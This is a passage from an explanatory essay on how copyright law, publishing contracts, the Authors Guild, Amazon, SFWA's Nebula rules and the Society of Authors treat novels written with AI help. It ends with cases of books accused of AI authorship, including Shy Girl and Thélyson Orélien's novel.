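| 3. Model supplies the plot, person writes the prose | All of her prose | Any generated wording she keeps, and possibly a very detailed plot |
| 4. Model rewrites the person's draft | Whatever remains perceptible of her draft | The model's new wording |
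| 5. Person rewrites the model's draft | Her rewriting | The generated wording that remains |
| 6. Model turns an outline into prose | Her edits and perhaps her arrangement | Nearly all of the prose |

The U.S. Copyright Office says that using a model to brainstorm doesn't affect copyright if the writer consults the output without incorporating it. It takes the same view of using a model to write a preliminary outline, a use that Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild had described to the Office.

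Case 3 is less certain than this suggests, because US courts have sometimes protected a detailed sequence of events as well as exact wording. A one-line premise from a model is only an idea, but a scene-by-scene plan that the writer follows closely might count as expression she didn't author. She would still own every sentence she wrote.

In cases 4 and 5, each writer's rights depend on how the text was made. If the model wrote the first draft and the writer replaced every sentence, little generated wording would be left to exclude from her copyright claim, although the model's dialogue and order of events might survive. If the writer wrote the first draft, the dialogue and order of events are hers even where the model replaced her words, but she would need her earlier drafts to prove it.

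### What the writer of the harbour novel would own

Her 600-word outline is her own writing, and copyright protects its wording. It may also protect some of the plot, if the turning points are specific enough. James Patterson's much longer outlines would give him a stronger claim to protection for his plots.

She also owns her edits. The last page, which she rewrote, is plainly hers. The rest of her 4,500 words are scattered through the book. A court would probably see little originality in a single changed adjective, but a reworked paragraph should easily be original enough.

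Her claim to the arrangement is weak. Moving the discovery of the forgery and rejecting two chapters were creative decisions about structure, but the model proposed most of the chapter plan and she kept most of its scenes. Shupe's registration suggests that the Copyright Office might accept such a claim, but not that a court would enforce it against someone who copied three chapters.

Someone who reprinted the entire novel would copy her last page and her edits, so she could sue over those. But he could leave them out and copy only the confrontation in which the harbourmaster straightens his tide tables, then change the names and put it in his own novel, provided he took no protected part of her outline. She would have no copyright in the gesture or in the sentences describing it. If the model had reproduced a passage from another novelist's book, that novelist could still object, whatever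 the outcome of the separate lawsuits over training data.

The copyist would have trouble knowing which sentences were safe to take, because the registration describes her contribution only briefly and nothing on the page distinguishes her words from the model's. This may deter some copying, but in court she would have to show which passages she had written, probably using saved drafts and chat logs.

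To register the book, she would claim the text she wrote and edited and, if she wished, the selection and arrangement of the scenes. She would have to exclude the generated text because it makes up 95% of the novel, far more than a de minimis amount. Copyright in her own contributions exists without registration, but American owners generally need to register before they can sue. If she claimed the whole text as hers, a defendant could use the false statement to attack the registration.

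### How the warranty of originality turns this into a contract risk

A publisher pays a novelist largely for exclusivity, since a book that anyone can reprint is worth less. So besides warranting that the book is original, she normally promises in the contract that she owns the rights she is granting and that the book doesn't infringe anyone else's. She also usually agrees to cover the publisher's losses if any of this proves untrue.

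The writer of the harbour novel would have difficulty with all of these promises. She could argue that an original work is one she didn't copy from somebody else, but it is harder to call the manuscript her own when a model wrote most of it. The promise of ownership is a more serious problem, because she can't grant exclusive American rights in sentences that nobody owns. She also can't easily check whether the model copied a passage.

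Depending on the contract, the publisher might cancel publication, demand that the novelist return her advance, or claim its costs, even if readers loved the novel and nobody copied it. She can largely avoid the problem by telling the publisher how she made the book before she signs and having the warranty changed to match, though the publisher may then offer less money or none.

The warranty creates much less risk in cases 1 and 2, where the writer wrote the prose and owns the rights. Some contracts go beyond copyright law and restrict the use of AI, so even a writer who only brainstormed with a model should read the clause. In case 4, a writer may sincerely think of the manuscript as hers even though she has accepted hundreds of generated sentences.

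### The British rule for computer-generated works

Britain has had a different rule since 1988. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act names as author the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The law firm RPC says in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* that for generative AI this will usually be the person who enters the prompts. Protection lasts fifty years from the making of the work.

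On that reading, the writer of the harbour novel could own the British copyright in the chapters she must disclaim in the United States. She could then truthfully promise a British publisher that she owned the British rights, but a promise that the manuscript was her own original work would be as doubtful as before.

Her position is less secure than the wording suggests. The British government reviewed the provision in 2022 and found no case that had applied it to AI. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the usual requirement that a work be original, which courts have tied to an author's own creative choices. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, from the legal blog IPKat, notes that some respondents to a later government consultation pointed out this contradiction.

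The UK government kept the provision after the 2022 review, but its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) moved towards abolishing it. According to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, ministers found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses this protection or that it affects creativity. They plan to keep monitoring it and propose to remove it unless evidence of its value appears. The legal publisher Mondaq stresses that they have made no firm commitment, so the March report left the 1988 rule in force.

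IPKat expects any repeal to deny protection to purely generated works but leave open the possibility of protecting AI-assisted ones. That would bring Britain closer to the American position, but countries that require a human author can still disagree about what that person must do. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing Internet Court held in 2023 that a man who had made a picture with an image generator was its author. The court saw his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments as personal expression. Japanese guidelines treat the number of attempts as a relevant factor, whereas the U.S. Copyright Office gives it no weight.

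### Ownership and credit

A copyright case decides who may stop others from copying a text, and that answer can differ from the answer about who deserves credit for it. Tolstoy is still the author of *Anna Karenina*, though its copyright expired long ago and anyone may copy it. Conversely, the British provision gives a legal author to works that it defines as having no human author.

Lawmakers also grant or refuse rights for reasons unrelated to who deserves praise. The U.S. Copyright Office opposes extra protection for generated material partly because large amounts of such material could make it harder for human authors to earn a living. That is a serious argument about incentives, but it would apply equally if everyone agreed that prompting took great talent.

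The judges' reasoning helps the novelists more than the allocation of rights does. In the commissioning cases, judges had to decide what a person contributes by giving instructions, and they reached roughly Sanderson's conclusion without considering AI, which supports his claim that the prompter didn't make the text. Their reasoning doesn't help much against someone who thinks a novel is chiefly its story, because copyright law excludes ideas from the start and so assumes the point in dispute. A writer who turns a model's plot into her own prose can own every sentence of the book, but a reader who loved it for the plot may still think she deserves only part of the credit.

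## Where authors' organisations, prizes and Amazon draw the line

Copyright law allows the writer of the harbour novel to sell it, although she would own very little of the text. But private organisations have their own rules on AI. The Authors Guild can refuse her its Human Authored mark, prize organisers can reject the book, and Amazon can require her to declare how she made it. These rules conflict most over cases 3, 4 and 5, where a person and a model both did substantial work.

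### The Authors Guild's advice to writers

The Authors Guild released its first best practices on AI on February 29, 2024 (Authors Guild, 2024). In an early, undated version of *AI Best Practices for Authors*, the Guild calls using generative AI "a personal decision". It advises writers to use a model as an assistant for brainstorming, editing and refining ideas, and to rewrite any generated text in their own voice. It says they must tell their publisher if a manuscript includes "an appreciable amount" of AI-generated text, characters or plot. This version corrects the terminology of an earlier one, so it may not match the February 2024 text exactly.

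By the summer of 2025 the Guild's advice was much blunter. The poet Terrey (2025) copied it out on July 21 in *Authors Guild recommendations for AI best use practices for using AI ethically*. The first recommendation had become "Do not use AI to write for you." The Guild told writers that "AI-generated text is not your authorship and not your voice", and that when they put such text in a book, "you are not writing—you are prompting". It also dropped the word "appreciable", so writers had to tell their publisher about any AI-generated text, characters or plot in a manuscript.

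The Guild's professional advice follows Sanderson's argument about commissioning. The Guild also claims that AI-generated text "adds nothing new or original to the world", even when the model was trained on the writer's own work. This judgement of quality is doubtful, since trained writers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues often preferred a fine-tuned model's passages to those by other trained writers. Sanderson's argument doesn't need the claim, because a chapter can be original and still not be the work of the person who asked for it.

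In its 2025 text, the Guild first tells writers not to let a model write for them. Its second recommendation is more permissive, asking writers who do use AI to develop a story or generate text to rewrite the result in their own voice "before adopting it". These recommendations are consistent if the Guild mainly cares about who worded the finished page. On that reading, it discourages case 5, in which a person rewrites a model's draft sentence by sentence, but doesn't rule it out.

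The Authors Guild restated its position in April 2026, after the publisher Hachette cancelled a novel that readers suspected a model had written. The Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* advises that anyone who claims to be the author of a work should have written the words. Research and outlining with AI are "generally permissible" if writers put any ideas they take from the model into their own words. But an "entirely AI-generated plotline", or characters adopted wholesale from a model, may breach the warranty of originality.

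The Guild reasons that "original" means the same in a publishing contract as in copyright law, where it requires a human author. This works well for text but less well for a bare premise, because a publisher could not own the premise anyway and so loses nothing if it came from ChatGPT. Friedman's *AI and Publishing* describes the Guild's guidelines as conservative and cautionary, and the Guild writes only that a generated plotline "may" breach the warranty.

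The Authors Guild's current guidance, *AI Best Practices for Authors* (2026), dates from May 2026. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Issues Updated AI Best Practices for Writers* (2026) reported two new sections, one on the legal and professional risks of using AI and the other on why some uses raise more concerns than others. The tone has changed again, and the guidance begins by describing generative AI as "a ubiquitous technology" that some writers already use.

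In its announcement of the revision, the Authors Guild distinguishes "background uses" from putting generated text in a manuscript. Background uses include research, asking a model for reactions to an idea, and fine-tuning a model on one's own work "without compromising your creative voice and thinking". Generated text creates legal problems with copyright and warranties, and the Guild warns that a writer who knowingly hides it when registering a book may be committing fraud.

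Fine-tuning seems out of place among the background uses, because in the 2025 text the Guild discussed it as a way to generate a new book in a writer's own style, and said that the writer should disclose it. Whether it is a background use depends on what the writer does with the output. A novelist who trains a model on her six published novels might only ask it which pet phrases she has used too often, and that would be a background use. If she has it draft her seventh novel, she is in case 6, with a better imitation of her voice.

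The Guild applies one objection to every category of use. AI companies trained all the major commercial models on books without their authors' permission, so even a use that leaves a writer's authorship intact may support a product that the Guild considers built on theft. This objection would apply equally to a novelist who used ChatGPT only to look up the depth of a harbour, though a reader of the guidance can easily mistake it for a view about who wrote the book.

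All of this is advice, which a writer can ignore unless her contract makes it binding. The Authors Guild has also drafted model clauses that would do this. Under one, the author must disclose any AI-generated text and keep it to a de minimis amount, and the publisher can't require her to use AI. Another prohibits the publisher from using AI to edit the manuscript substantively, apart from basic checks of spelling and grammar. Without that clause, an editor who runs chapters through a model could put generated sentences into a book whose author has never used one. In April the Authors Guild (2026) also objected after reports that people in publishing were uploading manuscripts to consumer chatbots without asking.

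### What a Human Authored mark certifies

The Authors Guild introduced its Human Authored mark in January 2025. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author verifies her identity, then registers a title and signs an agreement that its text contains no more than a trifling amount of AI-generated material. She receives a registration number and can put the mark on the cover. Guild members pay nothing and others pay $10 a title. Every co-author of a book and every contributor to an anthology has to sign.

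The Guild doesn't check the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, so it relies on the agreement. An author who certifies an AI-generated novel has broken the licence and infringed a trademark, and may have defrauded her readers. The Guild also asks the public to report misuse and limits how many new titles a person can register in a year. The limit would presumably hamper someone who publishes at Coral Hart's pace.

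Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishers also rely on an author's signed promises about her manuscript without verifying them first. The legal form is the same, but a publisher usually has an editor who gets to know the book well and an advance it can demand back, while the Guild has a ten-dollar fee and a public database. The mark is better understood as the author's promise, with penalties attached, than as a finding by the Guild.

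The Guild borrows its de minimis limit from the U.S. Copyright Office and gives no percentage. A limit of 1% would allow about 900 generated words in a 90,000-word novel, which is most of a scene and more than a trifling amount. The rules on editing are more helpful because they concern the kind of change as well as the amount. A writer may accept corrections to individual words, such as those Microsoft Word suggests, but may not have a model rewrite full sentences. The Guild considers a tool's edits more than de minimis if they add text or "appreciably" change it instead of just correcting errors.

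A model that changes "harbour master" to "harbourmaster" throughout a novel has corrected an error, even if it makes four hundred changes, but one that turns "He was angry and wouldn't answer" into "He straightened the tide tables and said nothing" has written a new sentence. One such sentence in a novel might count as trifling text, yet the change isn't trivial, and the Guild doesn't explain how it would decide. Few authors are likely to lose the mark over one sentence, but the rule is harder to apply for someone who accepted two hundred of them during a month of revision and no longer remembers which.

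The Guild has found it harder to draw a line on plots. It accepts AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". Its definition of Human Authored "looks at the text only", but the Guild adds that using a model to develop characters and plot "falls outside of the spirit" of the scheme, even if none of the model's wording appears. It reasons that a plot is "incorporated in the text".

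It isn't clear whether a book outside the spirit of the scheme is ineligible. The Guild uses much the same phrase about AI-generated cover art, which isn't part of the certified text either, and answers with a flat "No". It gives no such answer about plots. A novelist who took a detailed plot from Claude and wrote every sentence herself could sign the agreement in good faith, because her promise concerns the text. Another in the same position might read the passage about the spirit of the scheme and decide she can't.

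Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* criticised the scheme for permitting some uses of AI. Its writer quoted a rule that AI used for "research, brainstorming, or outlining does not disqualify a title", found such exceptions a little disappointing, and suspected a concession to publishing executives who favour the technology. The complaint has some force, because many people who see "Human Authored" on a cover will assume that a person also devised the story. But a ban on all brainstorming with AI would exclude Ajay Chowdhury, who writes all his own prose. It would also be impossible to enforce, because a discarded suggestion leaves no trace in the book.

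### Amazon's two categories

Amazon requires people who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing to declare AI-generated content, which it defines as "text, images, or translations created by an AI-based tool". According to the Authors Guild, writers must declare such content even if they edited it substantially. They must do so when they publish a new book or edit and republish an old one. If they created the content themselves and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, Amazon considers it AI-assisted and they needn't declare it.

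The writer of the harbour novel would therefore have to declare her book. Her 4,500 words of revision don't change this, and more revision wouldn't either, because Amazon's definition depends on what first created the text. The definition the Guild quotes also makes no exception for small amounts of generated text, so a novelist who wrote 29 chapters and had a model write the thirtieth must declare the text, as must someone who generated all thirty.

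The inclusion of translations is revealing. Someone who writes a novel in English and has a model translate it into Portuguese invented every character, scene and gesture in the Portuguese edition, but must still declare it. Amazon's category therefore concerns who produced the wording, and a declaration doesn't imply that the author contributed little else. (The Guild also keeps the two apart, by requiring a separate Human Authored certification for a translation.)

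A declaration has little consequence for the writer if nobody sees it. When the Guild last edited the 2025 text that Terrey copied, Amazon wasn't publishing the declarations, but the Guild hoped it would. Amazon's rule let people sell generated novels as long as they told Amazon the novels were generated.

### The Nebula rule that lasted a few hours

Members of SFWA, the science fiction and fantasy writers' association, nominate and vote for the Nebula Awards. In 2025 its board revised the award rules, mostly to deal with poetry, comics and the minimum size of a category, but it also added a rule on LLMs. SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, explained the LLM rule to members on December 19 in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). Hours later she replaced that letter with a second, *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025), which sets the old and new wordings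 side by side.

| | First rule | Amended rule, the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Works written by an LLM | Ineligible if "wholly written" with one | Ineligible if written "either wholly or partially" by one |
| Works that used an LLM "at any point during the writing process" | The writer discloses it and SFWA informs the voters | The writer discloses it and SFWA disqualifies the work |

The board had meant to leave the decision to SFWA's members. Vice president Anthony Eichenlaub summed up the thinking behind the year's revisions as "Trust the voters." SFWA would ask finalists about any LLM they had used and publish the answers with the ballot.

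Jason Sanford, an SFWA member who writes a column on the genre, was furious. In *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage* (Sanford, 2025), he pointed out that someone could have a model write an entire story, change a few words and qualify, because the story would no longer be "wholly" generated. The harbour novel would have passed this test if it had been science fiction, because the writer had changed 5% of the words.

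He also argued that a partly generated finalist takes a place from a story that a person wrote alone, and that a label on the ballot comes too late to help the writer who missed out. This is a good reason for a prize to be stricter than Amazon, which can list one more novel without removing another, whereas a Nebula shortlist has a limited number of places. But every finalist displaces somebody. The loss is unfair only if the story that used a model shouldn't have been competing, and his argument doesn't establish that.

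Sanford predicted that angry members would make SFWA back down, and he had to update his column within minutes. In her second letter, Ristau told members that SFWA didn't support using generative LLMs to produce creative work and that the earlier rule hadn't reflected the organisation's values.

The amended rule closed the loophole but created a different problem. Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, agrees that nobody should seek a prize for prose a model wrote, but objects that LLMs are now part of ordinary software such as Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Search. He imagines four writers. One asks ChatGPT whether anybody else has used her theme. Another asks Claude to find a mannerism she overuses so she can cut it. A third writes without AI but accepts suggestions from an editor who, unknown to her, got them from a model. The fourth looks up when a device was invented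 and follows a link in Google's AI summary. Under a literal reading of the rule, all four used an LLM during the writing process.

A commenter on Bernoff's post replied that these writers don't need AI, because a librarian could search for similar books and an ordinary text search could find the mannerism. That is a fair answer to the first two cases, but it doesn't help the third writer, who didn't know, or the fourth, who typed a question into a search engine and got a generated summary above the results. One of Sanford's readers, who welcomed the stricter rule, asked whether SFWA would now disqualify people for using Google.

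The board could have limited the rule to AI that a writer knowingly used, which would have protected a writer whose editor used it without her knowledge. Limiting the rule further, to generated text and story material in the finished work, would have allowed writers to use Google. The board did neither on December 19. It kept the duty to disclose but made the consequences more severe. An honest finalist, who risked losing some votes under the first rule, now loses her nomination, while a finalist who says nothing stays on the ballot unless somebody finds out.

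Three days later, on December 22, the whole board apologised. It wrote that it had tried to create rules that would inform voters about the many forms of LLM use but had "actually made things worse", and that both its approach and its wording were wrong. Bernoff dates the rule change to December 22, but the stricter version dates from December 19.

The apology didn't resolve the question about ordinary software. In it, SFWA said it doesn't accept "works created by generative LLMs" for the Nebulas or as a qualification for membership. This is narrower than the amended rule, since nobody would describe a novel as created by an LLM just because its author read a Google summary. The board asked members and other people in the field to report how writers were using LLMs, and planned to use the answers in later decisions about the awards.

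### The Society of Authors' week with a charter

The Society of Authors made a similar mistake ten months later, although its charter mainly covered what publishers do. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) announced the Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries on October 14, 2026. The Society had drawn it up with the Authors Guild, the Creators' Rights Alliance in Britain, and writers' organisations in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The novelists Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier supported it.

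In her statement, Chevalier complained of "authors using AI to write their books for them" and of publishers bringing out generated books with no author. She called the charter a step towards transparency, but it contains no rule about how much of a book an author must write.

The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) is a voluntary pledge for publishers, agents, prize bodies and similar organisations. Those that sign promise to:

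- assess the risks of each use of generative AI, including its effect on creators;
- train their staff and publish a policy on when they use it and when they don't;
- get consent before using a creator's work to train a model or to make a new work from it;
- prefer AI developers who license their training data, where such a service exists;
- say where AI-generated content forms a material part of a published work.

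In return, they expect creators to tell them when AI has "materially contributed to or forms a significant element of their work". The charter doesn't define "materially". Case 6 clearly counts and correcting spelling clearly doesn't, but a novelist and her publisher could disagree about a plot twist that came from ChatGPT.

The early signatories included the Society, the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand organisations and the publisher Alma Books. The Authors Guild had helped to create the charter but wasn't among them.

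Many of the Society's members said on Bluesky that they were appalled. The next day, in *CEO Blog*, its chief executive, Anna Ganley, apologised that the Society had "clearly failed to communicate" the charter's purpose (Ganley, 2026). She insisted that its position hadn't changed and that it still regarded generative AI as harmful to writers and the environment. She went further than many critics of AI, writing that no use of generative AI can ever be "truly ethical", given how companies had trained it, its environmental impact and the harm it does to disempowered communities.

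Her practical defence was that more and more publishers already use generative AI, and that some of their staff use it "in the shadows", where nobody can monitor it. She argued that the Society can't protect authors on its own, and that a public commitment would at least make publishers state how and where they use these systems. It would also give opponents of AI some influence over companies that aren't going to give it up.

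The novelist K. J. Charles responded on October 16 in *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*. She questioned why the Society had asked publishers to sign a charter of ethical use if, as Ganley had said, there can be no ethical use of generative AI. She also objected that, as far as she could see, none of the writers' organisations had consulted their members before signing on their behalf.

Charles thought Ganley's practical case was "jawdroppingly naive". She wrote that publishers who use AI to save on staff and freelancers already know that people will lose work, because that is the purpose. Reading the charter would not lead them to retrain the copy editors they were about to sack. She also argued that the Society would be lending its reputation to any company that wanted an ethical badge for its website, with no inspections and no consequences for breaking the pledge.

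The contradiction Charles found is real. The charter's signatories accept that "truly ethical" AI technology depends on fixing the problems with training data and the environment. However, the charter also asks them to promote "responsible and ethical use" in the meantime, which Ganley had just ruled out. Charles was less fair when she wrote that the charter required no action. It asks organisations to publish a policy on their websites, and authors can see whether they have. But it gives nobody the job of checking and sets no penalty.

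By October 19 the Society of Authors was surveying its members. In its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026), it asked whether a charter on accountability for AI had any value in principle, and suggested removing the word "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change. Two days later the Society withdrew from the charter. Davis (2026), in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, explained that this would allow time to listen to members, and that they would discuss the next steps at the annual general meeting on November 19. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) attributed the decision to the members' reaction and to Ganley's attempt to clarify the Society's position.

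The Society of Authors' withdrawal didn't end the charter, which had other signatories. Ganley said the Society would take its members' views back to its partners, according to *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software.

SFWA and the Society both thought they were asking for openness about AI use that was already happening, but some members of each took this as permission. Their reading was reasonable, because a rule that tells people to disclose a practice usually implies that they may continue it. The Human Authored scheme avoids this problem by certifying that a model didn't write the text. It doesn't need to define an acceptable generated book, so authors who disagree about that can all support it.

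SFWA, however, controls its own prize and could exclude what its members disliked, whereas the Society can't stop a publisher from using AI. Leaving the charter gave it no new power to do so. Charles may be right that the pledge would have changed nothing. If so, the members who defeated it were protecting the Society's reputation more than their own jobs.

### The six test cases under four rules

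The table applies each rule as literally as its wording allows. The Guild column uses the 2025 version of its advice, which is the most detailed about what a writer must tell her publisher. The Nebula column uses the rule as SFWA amended it on December 19, 2025.

| Case | Guild's advice | Human Authored | Amazon | Nebula Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model corrects spelling and grammar | Acceptable | Eligible | No declaration | Disqualified if the checker uses an LLM |
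| 2. Model helps with brainstorming | Acceptable | Eligible if the help is "very high level" | No declaration | Disqualified |
| 3. Model supplies the plot, person writes the prose | Tell the publisher; may breach the warranty | Text qualifies, but outside the scheme's spirit | No declaration | Disqualified |
| 4. Model rewrites the person's draft | Tell the publisher; breaches the warranty | Ineligible | Probably no declaration | Disqualified |
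| 5. Person rewrites the model's draft | Acceptable if truly in her own voice; tell the publisher what remains | Eligible only if almost no generated wording is left | Declaration | Disqualified |
| 6. Model turns an outline into prose | Advises against it; breaches the warranty | Ineligible | Declaration | Disqualified |

The rules are consistent on case 6, where the model wrote nearly everything, except that Amazon will sell the book. All of them except the Nebulas' also treat cases 1 and 2, where the person wrote nearly everything, as harmless.

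Much of the disagreement over the rest arises because the organisations need to know different things. Publishers buy rights, so the Guild bases its advice on the contract. The Human Authored mark is meant to show readers who wrote the words, so for that the Guild looks at the finished text. Amazon asks where the content came from, which a writer can answer without counting how many sentences a model wrote. SFWA's awards honour writers, and its members didn't want to honour anyone who had used a model at all.

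Cases 4 and 5 show how much these approaches differ. Suppose the writer drafts 60,000 words of the harbour novel herself and then has a model rewrite every sentence. She apparently needn't declare anything to Amazon, because she created the content and used AI to "refine" it, but she can't have the Human Authored mark. If the model instead writes the first draft and she replaces every sentence with her own, she must declare the book to Amazon, but her text could qualify for the mark. A reader who relied on Amazon's categories would therefore think the first book was more human, even though a model generated its sentences.

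Amazon could reply that a model which rewrites every sentence is creating text rather than improving it, but Amazon's definition doesn't specify where improving ends and creating begins. The rewrite that had the harbourmaster straighten his tide tables improved a dull sentence, but also gave him a new action. After a few hundred such changes, the writer still has her plot and most of her dialogue, but the model has invented many of the small things her characters do.

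Looking only at the finished text has the opposite weakness. In case 5, the writer may replace all the model's words but keep the rest of its draft, including who enters the room first and how long the harbourmaster lies. A translator preserves this layer between plot and wording. Amazon's rule covers it, perhaps by accident, because a book that began as a generated draft still counts as AI-generated however thoroughly she rewrites it. But the book also counts as AI-generated if she throws out the model's scenes and invents better ones, as good rewrites often do.

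Case 3 is hard for a different reason. The writer wrote all the prose herself and would own the copyright in every sentence. The Guild still objects, which it would have no reason to do if authorship lay only in the sentences. It tells her to inform her publisher, warns that she may be in breach of contract, and places her book outside the spirit of a scheme that is supposed to cover only text. Its early guidance also called for readers to be told when an author had followed a detailed outline from a model.

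The Guild's unease about a novelist who gets her outline from a model is reasonable, because plot is a large part of what many people admire in a novel. But treating the outline as important enough to put her authorship in doubt is hard to reconcile with the Guild's advice that a person who gives a model an outline is prompting, not writing. The two positions can be consistent if a novelist is supposed to supply both the story and the sentences. Even then, the writer in case 3 has done far more of the work than the writer in case 6, and the amended Nebula rule disqualifies them both without distinguishing between them.

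## Accused books and the problem of proof

All of these rules depend on how a book was written, and usually only the writer saw that happen. The Human Authored mark relies on self-certification, and publishers rely on a signed promise. In Book the Future's *L'IA comme révélateur*, a French newsletter, the American publisher Morgan Entrekin compares undeclared AI use to plagiarism, because both leave a publisher at the author's mercy. But a model's text usually has no single original that somebody could find and compare it with, as plagiarized text does.

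In 2026 publishers, agents and a prize jury had to act on suspicions they couldn't fully check. Three of the four novelists below deny using AI to write their books. The fourth, who won France's best-known literary prize, said he had used ChatGPT three times.

### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl*. Orbit, part of Hachette, then bought it. In mid-2025 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued that a model had written it. The University of Liverpool article on the case lists the user's reasons: almost every noun had an adjective, actions came with similes, descriptions came in threes, and certain words kept recurring. The accusation spread to TikTok and YouTube. The New York Times later showed Hachette what it considered evidence of AI use, and Hachette cancelled publication in the United States and Britain.

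Ballard denies having used AI herself. She says that an acquaintance she hired to work on the self-published version used AI tools.

Hachette told the Times that it had reviewed the text at length, but it hasn't said publicly that a model wrote the book. The cancellation is established, and Ballard says that AI played some part in an earlier version. It's unclear how much of the wording came from a model and whether she knew.

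If her account is right, the book contained some AI prose but she didn't conceal it, at least until she found out. This would hardly help her under a normal contract, which makes the author responsible for the text no matter who worked on it, but it matters a good deal to her reputation. A writer normally reads an edited manuscript and would notice heavy changes, but she couldn't tell from the changes alone that software had made them. Nobody has accused her of copying another writer's book.

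The American copyright rule also gave Hachette a reason to cancel the book without being certain that AI wrote it. A publisher may withdraw a book it thinks a human probably wrote if the remaining doubt could cost it enough money, but readers will still take the withdrawal as a judgment that AI wrote it.

### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, drew on his own life for his first novel, whose title means "It was that or die". Its protagonist flees gangs in Haiti and travels through several countries to Canada. Publishers in more than 20 countries bought the book, and Grasset reportedly paid €300,000 for the French rights, according to *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. On September 2 the Académie Goncourt put the novel on the sixteen-book longlist for its annual prize.

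About two weeks later, an anonymous account on X accused Orélien of using AI to write it. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), a digest of French press coverage, reports that the columnist Samuel Fitoussi later admitted belonging to the group behind the account. An analysis with the detector Pangram followed. Pangram's founder, Max Spero, said the novel undoubtedly contained AI text, but also that the software's analysis was statistical and left some uncertainty. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she had suspected AI before using a detector. She pointed to repeated turns of phrase, a rhythm of threes and a very uniform style. The Reddit user made a similar case against *Shy Girl*.

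Orélien denied the accusation and said he was "not sad, but angry" (Murua, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*). He linked the attacks to racism he had faced since arriving in France, and promised a dossier to prove that he had written the book. Grasset and Boréal, his original publisher in Quebec, defended him.

Journalists then examined his earlier work. La Presse found that a 2013 newspaper column was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article in The Philippine Star. Radio-Canada found phrases from a 1960 book in a novella that won an audience prize in 2010. According to a headline on the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's site, he has since admitted to plagiarism but still denies using AI. None of these findings concerns the text of the novel.

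The Académie removed the novel from its longlist on September 25. In its statement, it cited the plagiarism along with analyses by researchers and journalists, and called the book "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". One member, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the decision.

Accounts of the detector evidence conflict. AFP reported that different tools had produced different results and that AI use had not been conclusively established. A month later, the Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision on the radio, saying that everything converged whichever detector one used (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). He and AFP may have been referring to different tools or passages. If the result depends on the choice of detector, it is much weaker evidence than Claudel suggested.

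Boréal offered a different kind of evidence on October 21, when it announced that information confirmed in the previous few days indicated that AI had played a part in writing the novel, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the firm that he had never used it to create the book. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) quotes the statement, in which Boréal says it won't reprint the novel or publish Orélien's other books. Fabris (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, explains that the claim rests on traces in the files' metadata, which is information that software stores with a document, such as when someone created it and which program saved it.

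Legouge's *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026) points out that these traces don't show what the AI did. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) reports that Boréal said it couldn't establish how Orélien had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer. Headlines were less precise. Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) announced that his publisher had confirmed the use of AI to write the book, which many people will understand as outline-to-prose generation. But Boréal's phrase "writing process" could cover any of the six test cases.

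By then Orélien had stopped compiling his dossier, as Boréal confirmed in Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). He had said that he wanted to concentrate on his health, and an innocent person can give up, so stopping was not necessarily a confession. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Rowohlt objected to undisclosed AI use.

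The organisations that dropped him had different reasons. The Académie objected to AI prose and plagiarism, while Boréal and Rowohlt stressed that he hadn't told them. The plagiarism is the best established of the three, though it concerns other texts. Boréal's evidence supports some use of AI, but the claim that a model wrote most of the novel still rests on detectors and stylistic analysis. It's even possible that a model only checked or commented on his drafts. He would then have misled Boréal, as it claims, even though he was right that the model wrote none of the novel.

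### Philippe Jaenada's three uses of ChatGPT

When the Académie removed Orélien, it said it did not endorse "in any way" the creation of texts generated with the help of AI. It later gave its 2026 prize to Philippe Jaenada, a French novelist known for long books about real criminal cases. Jaenada said he had used ChatGPT three times.

The two decisions are consistent if Jaenada only asked the model factual questions, because that is research and the Académie's declaration was about generating text. But the number three doesn't settle whether that is all he did, since a single prompt can produce anything from a date to a 3,000-word chapter. The amended Nebula rule would have disqualified him either way.

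His case involves no known plagiarism, and he didn't conceal the use he described. The evidence is his own word, which is also what Ballard, Orélien and Mertens have offered. People tend to believe an admission more readily than a denial because the speaker loses something by making it. That is reasonable, but it favors a writer who admits to using a little AI over one who used none and can only say so.

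### *Wild Horse Country*

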